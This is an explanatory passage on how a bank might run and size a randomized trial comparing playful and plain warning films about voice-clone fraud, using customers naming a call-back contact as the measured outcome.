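A bank could find out whether a playful message about voice-clone fraud gets more people to act than a plain one. Test calls with cloned voices would come closest to measuring the real response, but they need volunteers who know that a test is coming. For a first trial, the bank could more easily measure a precaution that it can check for every customer.

Suppose the bank lets a customer name a relative as a "call-back contact" and give the relative's usual number. If the customer later tries to send a large sum to a new account and says it is for that relative, the bank holds the payment and rings the number. The real relative can say they never asked for money. The contact can confirm or deny a request but can't see the account, which limits what a controlling relative could do.

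The bank randomly assigns customers to three groups. One gets an email with a short, plain film about the fraud, another gets an email with the playful film about the grandfather, and the third gets an ordinary email about something else. Both films are the same length, describe the same fraud and end with the same link for naming a contact. The subject lines match the tone of the films because a joke is partly meant to attract attention. Unlike the zombie experiments, the trial would isolate the effect of the joke.

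The outcome is the share of all emailed customers, whether or not they opened the message, who have a confirmed contact after 30 days. When a customer fills in the form, the bank rings the relative and counts the contact as confirmed only if the relative answers and agrees. The bank registers this plan before the trial starts.

To choose the number of customers, the bank has to guess the results. Suppose 8% of those who get the plain email will complete the task. Humour's average effect on behaviour may be a d of about 0.10, going by the earlier rough estimate, and that would raise 8% to about 9.6%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual significance level, the number needed in each group is:

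n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.08 × 0.92 + 0.096 × 0.904] / (0.096 − 0.08)²

This comes to about 4,900, so the bank could use 5,000 per group, or 15,000 customers in all. It should first send each film to a few hundred other customers to check that the link works and people understand the task. If far fewer than 8% complete the task, the bank needs to redo the calculation before the main trial.

If 400 of the 5,000 customers in the plain group and 480 of the 5,000 in the playful group have a confirmed contact, the playful film did better by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 2.7). Among a million similar customers, it would produce about 16,000 more confirmed contacts than the plain film, though the true figure could plausibly be between 5,000 and 27,000. If the interval included zero, the bank would have little reason to pay for the playful film. If neither film did better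 than the unrelated email, the bank should drop both and make the task easier.

The bank should also check whether the playful film did harm. Three months later, it could send everyone the same plain notice about a real security change and compare the groups' response rates. If the rate is lower in the group sent the playful film, the joke may have made customers take the bank's warnings less seriously. The bank should also count complaints and ask a few customers who ignored the film what they thought of it.

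Even a successful trial wouldn't show that the film prevents fraud. Suppose one customer in 1,000 loses money to a cloned voice each year, and having a contact prevents every such loss. Raising the share of customers with a contact from 8% to 9.6% would then prevent about 16 losses a year per million customers. The bank would need more than 55 million customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. The test with cloned voices is a more practical next step.
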